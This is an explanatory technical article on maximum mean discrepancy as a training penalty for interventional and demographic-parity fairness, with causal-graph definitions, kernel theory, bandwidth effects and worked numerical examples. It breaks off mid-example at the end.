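# Maximum mean discrepancy as a fairness constraint on trained models

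## What does it mean for predictions to be fair under an intervention?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions. To keep a model from discriminating, researchers use MMD during training to measure the distance between its predictions for two groups, and penalise the model for the difference. The choice of distributions to compare depends on the definition of fairness. Older work compares predictions for the groups that appear in the data. More recent methods compare the predictions the model would make if an intervention set everyone's sex, for example, first to one value and then to the other.

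### Predictors and groups

A predictor is a trained model that takes a person's recorded features and returns a prediction, such as a credit score or an expected grade. We write h for the model, θ for the parameters that training adjusts, Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the true outcome. The sensitive attribute, A, is a feature such as sex or race whose influence on Ŷ somebody wants to limit.

Leaving A out of the model's inputs often fails to make its predictions fair, because other features carry the same information. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, describe a résumé-scoring system that Amazon began building in 2014 from ten years of its own recruiting data. By 2015 the team had noticed that it favoured men. Amazon made the system blind to gender, but had no guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in some other way, and abandoned the project in 2017.

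One can instead ignore the inputs and look only at what comes out. Demographic parity is the condition that predictions have the same distribution in every observed group:

P(Ŷ | A=0) = P(Ŷ | A=1)

The bar means "among people who have". For a yes-or-no decision, the condition means equal acceptance rates. For a numerical score it is more demanding, and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) defines it as equality of the whole conditional distribution across groups. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) gives a practical reason to match the whole distribution. A lender might equalise the share of each group that scores above 0.5 and then find the shares unequal after moving the cut-off to 0.7. If the distributions match, the shares are equal at every cut-off.

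Anyone with the data can check demographic parity without a theory of how the data arose, which is convenient but is also the criterion's weakness. In 1973 the graduate programmes at Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. But women tended to apply to departments with low acceptance rates, and a breakdown by department showed a slight tilt in their favour. Whether the overall gap is evidence of discrimination depends on what produced it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, argue that no purely statistical measure can settle this, even with unlimited data, because different causal mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern.

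### Causal graphs and the do-operation

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. The graph for Berkeley would have an arrow from gender to department, one from department to admission, and perhaps one directly from gender to admission. Each node has an equation that gives the variable's value from its direct causes and some random background factors.

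An intervention, written do(A=a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves all the other equations unchanged. On the diagram, this deletes every arrow into A. The variables downstream of A then change accordingly, and so does the prediction Ŷ. The interventional distribution of Ŷ, written P(Ŷ | do(A=a)), describes the predictions in a hypothetical population where everyone has A=a.

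*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds the prediction Ŷ to the causal graph as a node, with an arrow into it from every feature. The modeller knows the equation for Ŷ exactly, because it is the model h, but has to get the other equations from data and background knowledge. Nobody can assign people a sex or a race, so do(A=a) is a thought experiment about these equations, and its result is only as reliable as the graph.

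### Interventional fairness

The simplest causal criterion asks that the intervention make no difference to the predictions:

P(Ŷ | do(A=a)) = P(Ŷ | do(A=a′)) for all values a and a′

*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) states the criterion in this form for clinical models. The criterion is too strict for many decisions. Zuo and colleagues give the example of a construction company that hires partly on physical strength. Gender affects strength, which affects the hiring decision, so setting gender changes the predictions. Yet few people would call it discriminatory to require strength for work that needs it.

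Strength is an admissible attribute here, meaning that the sensitive attribute may legitimately affect the prediction through it. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses a similar case, in which applicants' physical test scores are admissible but their medical results and education are not. Similarly, American anti-discrimination law lets an employer defend a practice that hits one group harder by showing "business necessity" (Plečko and Bareinboim). The admissible attributes cannot be determined from the data, and Salimi and colleagues require the user to specify them.

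With admissible attributes X_ad, interventional fairness becomes

P(Ŷ | do(A=a), do(X_ad=x)) = P(Ŷ | do(A=a′), do(X_ad=x)) for all a, a′ and x

Suppose we set everyone's strength to x and then switch everyone's gender. If the predictions change, gender affects them by some route other than strength.

Zuo and colleagues and Chikahara both credit this definition to Salimi and colleagues, who use the term more strictly. They call an algorithm interventionally fair only if the equality holds no matter which other features are held fixed, and "justifiably fair" if it holds for every set of features that contains the admissible ones. The MMD methods check only the set of admissible attributes itself, so they can pass some unfair algorithms. Salimi and colleagues describe a college where one department admits only qualified men, the other admits only qualified women, and applicants of both sexes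 choose between the two at random. With no admissible attributes, the college passes because setting gender leaves the overall admission rate unchanged. But if the department is also held fixed, the admission rate in the first department is one half for men and zero for women.

### A worked example

Let A be 0 or 1, and let U be a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), independent of A. Set X = A + U. One can think of X as a test score on which group 1 does a point better on average. The predictor is linear,

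Ŷ = wX + vA

and training chooses the two weights, w and v. Under do(A=a) the score becomes a + U, and so

Ŷ = w(a + U) + va = (w + v)a + wU

This is a normal distribution with mean (w+v)a and variance w². The two interventions therefore give bell curves of the same width, with centres w+v apart.

If we drop A from the model by setting v = 0, the curves stay w apart, because X carries the effect of A into the prediction. If we instead set v = −w, then Ŷ = w(X − A) = wU under either intervention, and the curves coincide. So the model has to use A as an input to remove A's effect from the prediction.

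*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version of this example, least-squares regression of accidents on car colour alone gives an unfair predictor. Adding race to the regression makes the predictor fair, because the weight on race exactly cancels what race contributes to colour.

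This result depends on accidents being unrelated to race. Suppose instead that the true outcome is Y = U + ηA, so that A shifts the outcome by η. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts success after graduation, where social discrimination by gender affects both grades and later careers. The best-fitting weights are then w = 1 and v = η − 1, and the interventional distributions are η apart. An accurate model reproduces the real gap in outcomes unless something in its training counteracts it.

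The verdicts change again if X is admissible. Holding X at x by intervention gives Ŷ = wx + va, which depends on A unless v = 0. The predictor with v = 0, which was unfair before, is now fair, and the predictor with v = −w is unfair. If X is the score on a lifting test and the job is lifting, it is fair to use the raw score and unfair to deduct a point from group 1. The data and models are the same in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because of the judgement about whether X is admissible.

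### Why intervening differs from observing

Nothing causes A in the example so far, so the two groups differ only because of A's effects. Real groups often differ for other reasons. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) uses diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as the sensitive attribute. If diagnosis rates vary with a family's socioeconomic status, and status separately affects school results, pupils with and without a diagnosis would differ in their results even if the diagnosis had no effect.

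We can calculate the size of this by adding a common cause Z to the example. Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Of the people with Z=1, 80% have A=1, compared with 20% of the people with Z=0. Z also raises the score, so X = A + Z + U.

Among people observed to have A=1, 80% have Z=1, and their average score is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Among people observed to have A=0, the average is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the observed gap is 1.6. An intervention on A does not change Z, so half the population has Z=1 whichever value A is set to. The averages are then 1.5 under do(A=1) and 0.5 under do(A=0), a gap of 1. The other 0.6 of the observed gap comes from the difference in Z between the two observed groups.

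A predictor that closes one gap now leaves the other open. With w = 1, the differences in average prediction between A=1 and A=0 are:

| Weight on A | Observed gap | Interventional gap |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| v = −1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| v = −1.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The middle row is interventionally fair but violates demographic parity. The bottom row equalises the observed averages by overcorrecting, removing group 1's benefit from Z as well as its benefit from A. Whether that is wrong depends on what Z is. Someone who thinks the advantage in Z is itself unjust may prefer the bottom row.

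If A has no causes in the graph, intervening on it gives the same distribution as observing it, because do(A=a) has no arrows to delete, as Salimi and colleagues point out. If no attribute is admissible either, interventional fairness is the same requirement as demographic parity, and the causal graph adds nothing to a comparison of the observed groups. This case may be common, since Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to share no causes with the outcome. However, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses a graph in which birthplace is a common cause of race and a recidivism score.

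Demographic parity and interventional fairness can disagree when there are admissible attributes, even if nothing causes the sensitive attribute A. Salimi and colleagues construct two example colleges, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants and with department as the admissible attribute. In the first college, one department admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and the other does the reverse. Most men and most women apply to the department that favors the other sex, so 32 of each are admitted. The college therefore satisfies demographic parity although both departments discriminate, and it correctly fails interventional fairness.

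In the second college, 50 men and 50 women get in, and both departments look at qualifications alone. Department A admits all 10 of its male applicants and 40 of its 50 women, while department B admits 40 of 90 men and 10 of 50 women. Women are admitted at a lower rate in both departments because the men and women who chose each one were not equally qualified. Half of each sex is qualified overall, so if an intervention sent everyone to department A, half of each would get in. The college is therefore interventionally fair. Comparing admission rates within departments would wrongly make it look unfair, because grouping people by the value an attribute happens to have is different from setting that value by intervention.

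### The individual version

Interventional fairness applies to populations, while Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness applies to each person. Counterfactual fairness requires that, given everything known about an individual, the prediction have the same distribution as if that individual had belonged to another group. In the first worked example, someone with A=1 and X=1.7 must have U=0.7. With A=0, the same person would have X=0.7, and the predictor with v = −w returns 0.7w in both cases.

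That calculation assumes that a person keeps the same U in both worlds, which no experiment can check. This assumption matters in a dispute over whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for the Berkeley graph without hidden common causes. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the converse also roughly holds. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gave a counterexample and showed that the converse needs strong assumptions of this kind. Equal distributions can therefore hide unequal treatment of individuals. Interventional fairness has the advantage that it can be tested on ordinary data, given enough of the causal graph.

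### From a definition to a training target

Zuo and colleagues prove that a predictor is exactly interventionally fair if it uses only admissible attributes and features that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. Discarding every other feature reduces accuracy, and sometimes leaves nothing to predict from. In a credit dataset they study, for example, the sensitive attribute is age, which may affect every other feature.

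They therefore let the model use all the available features and aim for approximate fairness. Training minimises the prediction error plus a weight, λ, times the gap between the interventional distributions. Chikahara sets up the problem in the same way. The definition of fairness compares two whole distributions, with a separate equation for every possible value of the prediction, but the gap must be a single number that training can reduce by adjusting θ.

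The difference in acceptance rates is enough for yes-or-no predictions, but for scores the difference in averages can miss a great deal. In the bottom row of the table, the two observed groups have the same average prediction and the same variance. Their distributions are mirror images, with the longer tail on the left for one group and on the right for the other, so demographic parity in the full sense still fails. A penalty on differences in average and variance would be zero here. The number has to reflect differences in shape too, and it has to be computable from a finite sample of predictions.

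## What is the maximum mean discrepancy?

Averaging a function of the prediction, rather than the prediction itself, can capture the shape of a distribution. For example, if two groups have the same average prediction but one group's predictions vary more, the averages of the squared prediction differ. Two distributions are identical exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. MMD therefore compares two distributions by averaging each function in a particular family under both and taking the largest difference.

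Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed MMD in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* to decide whether two sets of measurements, such as gene-activity readings from two laboratories, come from the same distribution. Zuo and colleagues use it to compare a model's predictions under two interventions.

Call the two distributions P and Q. For interventional fairness, P is the distribution of Ŷ under do(A=0) and Q is its distribution under do(A=1). For demographic parity, P and Q are the distributions of Ŷ in the two observed groups, and the mathematics is the same. Let S and S′ be independent random predictions from P, and T and T′ independent random predictions from Q.

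### Kernels and features

A kernel k(y,y′) measures how similar two predictions are. The Gaussian kernel,

k(y,y′) = exp(−(y−y′)²/(2γ²))

equals 1 when the predictions are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets the scale. Predictions one bandwidth apart have a similarity of 0.61, and predictions three bandwidths apart have a similarity of 0.01.

Not every measure of similarity is a kernel. A kernel must be positive definite, which means that for any predictions y₁, …, yₙ and any numbers a₁, …, aₙ, the sum of aᵢaⱼk(yᵢ,yⱼ) over all i and j is never negative. This condition guarantees that each prediction y has a vector of features, φ(y), with

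k(y,y′) = ⟨φ(y), φ(y′)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The linear kernel yy′ has a single feature, y itself. The quadratic kernel (1+yy′)² expands to 1 + 2yy′ + y²y′², so its features are 1, √2·y and y². The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, which for γ = 1 are yⁿexp(−y²/2)/√(n!) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. There is no need to compute them, because the kernel gives their inner product directly.

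A weighted sum of the features is a function of the prediction, f(y) = ⟨f, φ(y)⟩, where the f on the right is the vector of weights. With the quadratic kernel, these functions are the parabolas, straight lines and constants. All the functions that can be built this way from a kernel form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each kernel has exactly one such space (*A One-Sample Test for Normality with Kernel Methods*, 2015). The norm of a function, ‖f‖, is the length of its weight vector.

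For the Gaussian kernel, the norm limits how high and how steep a function can be. A function of norm 1 stays between −1 and 1, and its slope never exceeds 1/γ. Both limits follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Every feature vector φ(y) has length 1, and two predictions a distance d apart have feature vectors at most d/γ apart. A function of norm 1 can therefore rise and fall quickly only when the bandwidth γ is small.

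### Mean embeddings

The mean embedding of P is its average feature vector, μ_P = E[φ(S)]. With the quadratic kernel it is (1, √2·E[S], E[S²]), a record of the mean and the average square. Once we have the mean embedding, the average of any function in the RKHS takes one inner product:

E[f(S)] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩

Gretton and colleagues show that the mean embedding exists if the average of √k(S,S) is finite. With the Gaussian kernel, k(y,y) is always 1, so every distribution has a mean embedding. With the linear kernel, the condition is that |S| has a finite average. The Cauchy distribution fails this condition because its tails are too heavy for it to have a mean. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) shows that the condition holds for every distribution only if k(y,y) is bounded.

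The mean embedding is also a function whose value at y is E[k(S,y)], the average similarity between y and a random prediction S from P. For a standard normal distribution and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, this function is exp(−y²/4)/√2, a bell curve wider than the standard normal density. *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (2020) gives the corresponding formula for any normal distribution.

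### The largest difference in averages

Gretton and colleagues define MMD as

MMD(P,Q) = the largest value of E[f(S)] − E[f(T)] over all f in the RKHS with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

Without the limit on the norm, the largest value would be infinite, because doubling a function doubles the difference in its averages. Restricting f to the RKHS also has a practical purpose. The set of all bounded continuous functions can tell any two distributions apart, but it is too rich to use with samples. Someone with 100 predictions from each distribution could draw a curve that spikes upwards at those from P and downwards at those from Q, and would find a large difference even if P and Q were identical.

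The definition seems to require a search through infinitely many functions, but the mean embeddings make the search unnecessary. The difference in averages is

E[f(S)] − E[f(T)] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩ − ⟨f, μ_Q⟩ = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩

Among vectors f of length at most 1, the inner product with μ_P − μ_Q is largest when f has length 1 and points in the same direction. It then equals the length of μ_P − μ_Q, so

MMD(P,Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

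The largest difference in averages is thus the distance between the two mean embeddings. Like any distance, it obeys the triangle inequality, which helps when the sensitive attribute has more than two values. If the distributions of predictions under do(A=0) and do(A=2) are each within 0.1 of the distribution under do(A=1), they are within 0.2 of each other.

Gretton and colleagues use the name "witness function" for the function that attains the maximum. Its value at y is proportional to E[k(S,y)] − E[k(T,y)], so it is positive where predictions from P are more similar to y on average than predictions from Q, and negative where they are less similar. They plot it for a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

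In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn interpret the functions f as utility functions. If a prediction Ŷ determines someone's salary, f(Ŷ) can represent the value that person places on the result, and E[f(Ŷ)] the expected utility of a member of the group. An MMD of at most ε then means that the two groups' expected utilities differ by at most ε for every utility function in the RKHS with norm at most 1. The paper concerns observed groups, but the argument also applies to interventions.

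### Three expected similarities

Squaring the distance and multiplying out, as in (a−b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, gives the form that people use in calculations:

MMD²(P,Q) = E[k(S,S′)] + E[k(T,T′)] − 2E[k(S,T)]

Each of the first two terms is the average similarity of two random predictions from the same distribution. The third is twice the average similarity of predictions from different distributions. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. If predictions from P tend to be closer to each other than to predictions from Q, and the same holds for Q, the result is positive. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD lies between 0 and 2, and it approaches 2 when each distribution is concentrated at one point and the two points are far apart.

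Features no longer appear in this formula. Given samples of predictions, one can replace each expectation with an average over pairs.

For normal distributions we can work out the expectations exactly. Let P have mean m and variance s², and let Q have mean m′ and variance s′². The difference S − T is then also normal, with mean m − m′ and variance s² + s′². Averaging the Gaussian kernel over this difference gives

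E[k(S,T)] = γ/√(γ² + s² + s′²) · exp(−(m−m′)²/(2(γ² + s² + s′²)))

The same formula gives E[k(S,S′)] if we put m′ = m and s′ = s.

In the first worked example of the previous section, the predictor that uses the score X alone, with w = 1 and v = 0, has the interventional distributions N(0,1) and N(1,1), where N(m,s²) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance s². With γ = 1, two predictions under the same intervention have an average similarity of 1/√3, about 0.577. Predictions under different interventions have an average similarity of exp(−1/6)/√3, about 0.489. The squared MMD is

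(2/√3)(1 − exp(−1/6)) ≈ 0.177

and MMD itself is about 0.42. The fair predictor, with v = −1, has the same distribution under both interventions, so its MMD is 0.

Now suppose that a model's scores follow N(0,1) under one intervention and N(0,4) under the other. The averages are equal, but the second set of scores spreads twice as widely. A programme that accepts everyone with a score above 2 would take 2% of people in the first case and 16% in the second. The three expected similarities are 1/√3, 1/√9 and 1/√6, and the squared MMD is

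1/√3 + 1/3 − 2/√6 ≈ 0.094

The kernel mean embedding of a normal distribution has a known formula when the kernel is Gaussian. Deriving such formulas can be hard, so *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Briol, Gessner and colleagues, 2025) catalogues other pairs of kernel and distribution for which they are known.

### Which differences a kernel can miss

With the linear kernel, the squared MMD is the squared difference in means, (E[S] − E[T])², so it is 0 between N(0,1) and N(0,4). An MMD of zero guarantees identical distributions only if the kernel is characteristic, and the linear kernel is not.

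Sriperumbudur and colleagues work out some other cases. A constant kernel treats all predictions as equally similar, so its MMD is always 0. For single-number predictions, the quadratic kernel (1+yy′)² gives

MMD² = 2(E[S] − E[T])² + (E[S²] − E[T²])²

This is zero whenever the means and variances match, even if the distributions differ in other ways. Higher powers detect more differences, but not all of them. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) studies a cubic kernel that researchers use to grade image generators. In one dimension the kernel is (1+yy′)³, and its squared MMD is a weighted sum of the squared differences in the averages of y, y² and y³. The squared MMD is therefore zero whenever those three averages match, even if the distributions differ.

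The table gives the squared MMD for four pairs of distributions. The third pair consists of the mirror-image distributions from the end of the previous section (w = 1, v = −1.6). The fourth pair is a normal and a Laplace distribution, both with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Pair of distributions | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Gaussian, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) and N(1,1) | 1 | 3 | 22 | 0.177 |
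| N(0,1) and N(0,4) | 0 | 9 | 27 | 0.094 |
| Mirror images | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.0003 |
| Normal and Laplace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The kernels have different scales, so sizes are comparable only within a column. The zeros are the important entries. The Gaussian column has none, and would have none for any other pair of different distributions, because the Gaussian kernel is characteristic. But the MMD can still be small with a characteristic kernel. The Gaussian kernel's squared MMD is about 600 times smaller for the mirror images than for the one-point shift.

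### Frequencies and the meaning of the bandwidth

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when two distributions are identical, but some differences barely increase it. Both properties are easier to see when MMD is written in terms of frequencies. At each frequency ω, the characteristic function of P, c_P(ω) = E[exp(iωS)], combines the averages of cos(ωS) and sin(ωS) over P into one complex number. Two distributions with the same characteristic function at every frequency are identical.

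Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that for any bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on the difference y − y′,

MMD²(P,Q) = ∫ |c_P(ω) − c_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω)

Here Λ is a set of non-negative weights on the frequencies, given by the Fourier transform of the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, the weights form a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/γ. The squared MMD is then the average squared gap between the two characteristic functions at frequencies drawn at random from that distribution.

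For N(0,1) and N(1,1), the squared gap at frequency ω is 2exp(−ω²)(1 − cos ω). *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2016) derives the integral of this expression for a general kernel of this type. With the Gaussian weights for γ = 1, the integral is again 0.177.

A kernel of this type is characteristic if and only if every interval of frequencies has some weight, though the weights may be zero at isolated points. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic because its weights are positive everywhere. The sinc kernel, sin(σ(y−y′))/(y−y′), is not, because all its weight is on frequencies between −σ and σ. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give an example in which they add a small ripple, made only of frequencies outside that range, to the density of a Cauchy distribution. This changes the distribution, but the sinc kernel's MMD between the new distribution and the original is exactly zero.

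The bandwidth γ determines which frequencies count. About 95% of the Gaussian kernel's weight lies on frequencies below 2/γ, which correspond to waves longer than about three bandwidths. Differences between P and Q that appear only at shorter wavelengths contribute little. The kernel can also be thought of as blurring the predictions. MMD between P and Q is proportional to the square root of the integrated squared difference between their densities after independent normal noise with standard deviation γ/√2 is added to every prediction.

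Here is the squared MMD of three of the earlier pairs at different bandwidths:

| Pair of distributions | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) and N(1,1) | 0.031 | 0.177 | 0.010 |
| N(0,1) and N(0,4) | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.0006 |
| Mirror images | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.00000001 |

With a very wide bandwidth, nearly all the weight lies near frequency zero, where two characteristic functions differ mainly because of their distributions' means. The squared MMD is then roughly the squared difference in means divided by γ², as Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show. Differences in variance are scaled by only 1/γ⁴, and the asymmetry of the mirror images by 1/γ⁶. A Gaussian kernel with γ = 10 is still characteristic, but for these distributions it behaves almost like the linear kernel. A penalty based on it would push a model to equalise average predictions but do little about other differences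 between the distributions.

A very narrow bandwidth has a different drawback. The kernel is close to zero unless two predictions nearly coincide, so all three expected similarities are small, and the squared MMD shrinks in proportion to γ, whatever the difference between the distributions. Dividing by γ corrects for this, and the result approaches a multiple of the integrated squared difference between the two densities, without any blurring. That quantity is sensitive to fine detail but does not measure how far apart the predictions are. Two groups with scores packed tightly around 0.50 and 0.55 would look as different as groups with scores packed around 0 and 1.

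Whether a given γ is wide or narrow depends on the scale of the predictions. If a school converts its grades from a 20-point scale to a 100-point scale, γ has to grow fivefold for MMD to stay the same. A common default for γ is the median distance between pairs of data points.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested that default on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of music, a recording or an image. They compared samples of 780 embeddings with samples altered in a known way. In the music and audio data, a test based on the default bandwidth detected a small shift of the mean in every run. When they rotated the cloud of points, which keeps the mean and the total variance unchanged, the test detected the change in at most 4 of 20 runs. Cutting γ² to between a twentieth and a tenth of the default raised this to at least 18 of 20. But at a hundredth of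 the default, the test missed the shift of the mean in most runs. These embeddings have between 128 and 2,048 dimensions, so the figures do not carry over to a single predicted score, but they do show that a test can miss a change because the bandwidth is too large or too small.

One remedy is to use several bandwidths. Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, train a neural network to compute features of people that a test cannot use to tell their sensitive attribute. With one Gaussian kernel, the network could learn features that still reveal the attribute at a scale the kernel barely detects, so they check a range of bandwidths and train against the one that separates the groups best.

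### Yes-or-no predictions

All this machinery is superfluous if the prediction can only be 0 or 1. Let p be the share of people who get a 1 under P, and q the share under Q. For any function f, the difference in averages is

E[f(S)] − E[f(T)] = (p − q)(f(1) − f(0))

The choice of f only changes the factor that multiplies p − q. Writing out the three expected similarities gives

MMD² = (p − q)² · [k(0,0) + k(1,1) − 2k(0,1)]

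The bracket depends on the kernel but not on the predictions. It is 1 for the linear kernel and 2(1 − exp(−1/(2γ²))) for the Gaussian, or about 0.79 with γ = 1. Every kernel therefore ranks models in the same order as the plain difference in acceptance rates, except those for which the bracket is zero, such as a constant kernel. Changing the bandwidth has the same effect as changing the penalty weight λ. In their experiment on loan defaults, where the outcome is yes or no, Zuo and colleagues report the absolute difference in average predictions instead of MMD.

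The choice of kernel starts to matter when there are three or more categories, such as reject, waiting list and admit. The simplest kernel assigns a similarity of 1 to identical outcomes and a smaller number r to any two different ones. *Generative and Latent Mean Map Kernels* (2010) gives the expected similarity for this kind of kernel, which implies that the squared MMD is (1 − r) times the sum of the squared differences in each category's share. A kernel that treats admission as more similar to the waiting list than to rejection would weight those differences differently.

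Many classifiers compute a probability before they give a yes or no, and that probability can be treated as a score. Suppose that under one intervention a model gives everyone a probability of 0.5, while under the other it gives half the people 0.1 and half 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so the difference in means is zero. But a lender that approves everyone above 0.6 would approve nobody in the first case and half the people in the second. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD between the two sets of probabilities is 0.017 for γ = 1 and 1.23 for γ = 0.2. The first value is small because probabilities never differ by more than 1, which makes a bandwidth of 1 wide.

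## What does a small MMD say about fairness, and how do other distances compare?

With a characteristic kernel, an MMD of zero between a model's predictions under do(A=0) and do(A=1) means the two distributions are identical. For any cut-off, the share of people who score above it is then the same under both interventions.

Training rarely brings the MMD to exactly zero, so people have to interpret small positive values, which guarantee less about fairness than one might expect.

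### Small values and cut-offs

Suppose a model gives everyone a score 0.01 below the cut-off under do(A=0), and 0.01 above it under do(A=1). Nobody passes under the first intervention and everybody passes under the second, so the selection rates differ by 100 percentage points. Each distribution is a single point, and with a Gaussian kernel

MMD² = 2(1 − exp(−0.02²/(2γ²)))

For γ = 1 this makes the MMD 0.02, on a scale that runs up to √2, or about 1.41.

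Another model can have almost the same MMD and be nearly harmless. The mirror-image distributions from the previous two sections have an MMD of 0.017, but their selection rates differ by at most 1.2 points at any cut-off. With γ = 1, the kernel treats scores 0.02 apart as practically equal, whether or not a cut-off lies between them.

How much damage a small shift does depends on how tightly the scores cluster. Here are pairs of normal distributions with means 0.02 apart and the cut-off halfway between:

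| Standard deviation of the scores | MMD, γ = 1 | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 8 points |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 68 points |

A narrower bandwidth helps, and with γ = 0.01 the MMD in the original example is 1.31, close to the maximum. But γ then has to suit the distance between the scores, which changes during training. If the cut-off is already known, it may be better to penalise the gap in selection rates there directly, using a smooth approximation.

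Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, argue that a related kernel penalty need not reach zero, because the distributions converge as it approaches zero. But this convergence is "weak", which means selection rates are guaranteed to converge at every cut-off except where the limiting distribution has positive probability. If the two scores in the example move toward the cut-off, the MMD goes to zero but the gap stays at 100 points, because the limiting distribution puts all its probability at the cut-off.

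### The definition of approximate fairness

Zuo and colleagues state their goal as ε-approximate interventional fairness. A predictor has this property if

|P(Ŷ=y | do(A=a), do(X_ad=x)) − P(Ŷ=y | do(A=a′), do(X_ad=x))| ≤ ε

for all values x of the admissible attributes and any a′ ≠ a. They first write the training penalty in terms of this difference, but to compute it they put MMD in its place, and remark that other measures would also do.

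The MMD penalty does not enforce the definition, because a small penalty does not imply a small ε. In the cut-off example, the lower score has probability 1 under one intervention and 0 under the other, so the predictor satisfies the definition only for ε = 1, the worst possible value, even though its MMD is 0.02.

The definition also has a weakness, because it compares one value of y at a time. Suppose grades run from 0 to 999, and a model spreads its predictions evenly over the grades below 500 under one intervention and evenly over the rest under the other. Every grade predicted under the second intervention is higher than every grade predicted under the first, but the probability of any single grade differs by only 0.002. For a continuous score, the probability of each exact value is zero, so every model would satisfy the definition. Reading P as a density avoids that, but then ε depends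 on the units of the score. MMD captures the difference in the grades example much better, provided the bandwidth is not tiny or enormous compared with 500.

Rychener and colleagues avoid this problem with a definition for observed groups. It requires P(Ŷ ≤ τ) to differ between groups by at most ε at every cut-off τ, so ε is the largest gap in selection rates it allows. A small MMD does not guarantee this either, as the cut-off example shows.

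### The bound that does hold

The previous section showed that the difference in the averages of f is the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|E[f(S)] − E[f(T)]| ≤ ‖f‖ · MMD(P,Q)

for any function f in the RKHS. Selection at a cut-off corresponds to a function that jumps from 0 to 1, and the Gaussian kernel's RKHS contains no such function, because the slope of f can never exceed ‖f‖/γ. One can replace the jump with a steep rise. For γ = 1, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 between two scores 0.02 apart needs a norm of at least 50. The bound is then 50 × 0.02 = 1, which permits a gap of 100 points, and the cut-off example has exactly that gap.

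A more useful bound goes in the opposite direction. With a Gaussian kernel, functions of norm 1 stay between −1 and 1, so the MMD is at most twice the largest difference in the probability of any event. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves a general version of this bound. The unfair predictor in the first worked example has an MMD of 0.42, so some event must be at least 21 percentage points more likely under one intervention than under the other; the actual largest difference is 38 points. A large MMD therefore proves that the predictions differ substantially, but predictions with a small MMD may still differ in ways that matter for some purposes.

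### Whose utility?

The utility interpretation from the previous section is based on the bound on averages. Rychener and colleagues explain it with a thought experiment in which you judge a model before birth, without knowing your own features, group or preferences. You might call the model fair to within ε if, for every utility function you could turn out to have, the two groups' expected utilities differ by at most ε.

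Several distances between distributions fit this scheme, each with its own family of utility functions. The largest gap in selection rates corresponds to people who care only about clearing some cut-off. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's predictions would have to move to match the other's, corresponds to all utility functions with a slope between −1 and 1. MMD corresponds to all functions in the RKHS with norm at most 1. Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer the gap in selection rates to the other distances.

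That is fair mathematically, but some of these families describe people better than others. A loan applicant facing a fixed cut-off has a utility function with a jump, and the Gaussian RKHS contains no such functions. It also excludes the linear utility function of someone who values every extra pound of salary equally. Suppose a model predicts 0 for everyone under one intervention, while under the other it predicts 10,000 for one person in a thousand and 0 for the rest. The average predictions differ by 10, but with γ = 1 the MMD is only 0.0014. The RKHS does contain functions that rise and fall repeatedly, but hardly anyone's satisfaction with a salary behaves like that.

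### Equal distributions can hide unequal treatment

Even an MMD of exactly zero says nothing about individuals. Take the first worked example, X = A + U with U standard normal, and the predictor

Ŷ = (1 − 2A)(X − A)

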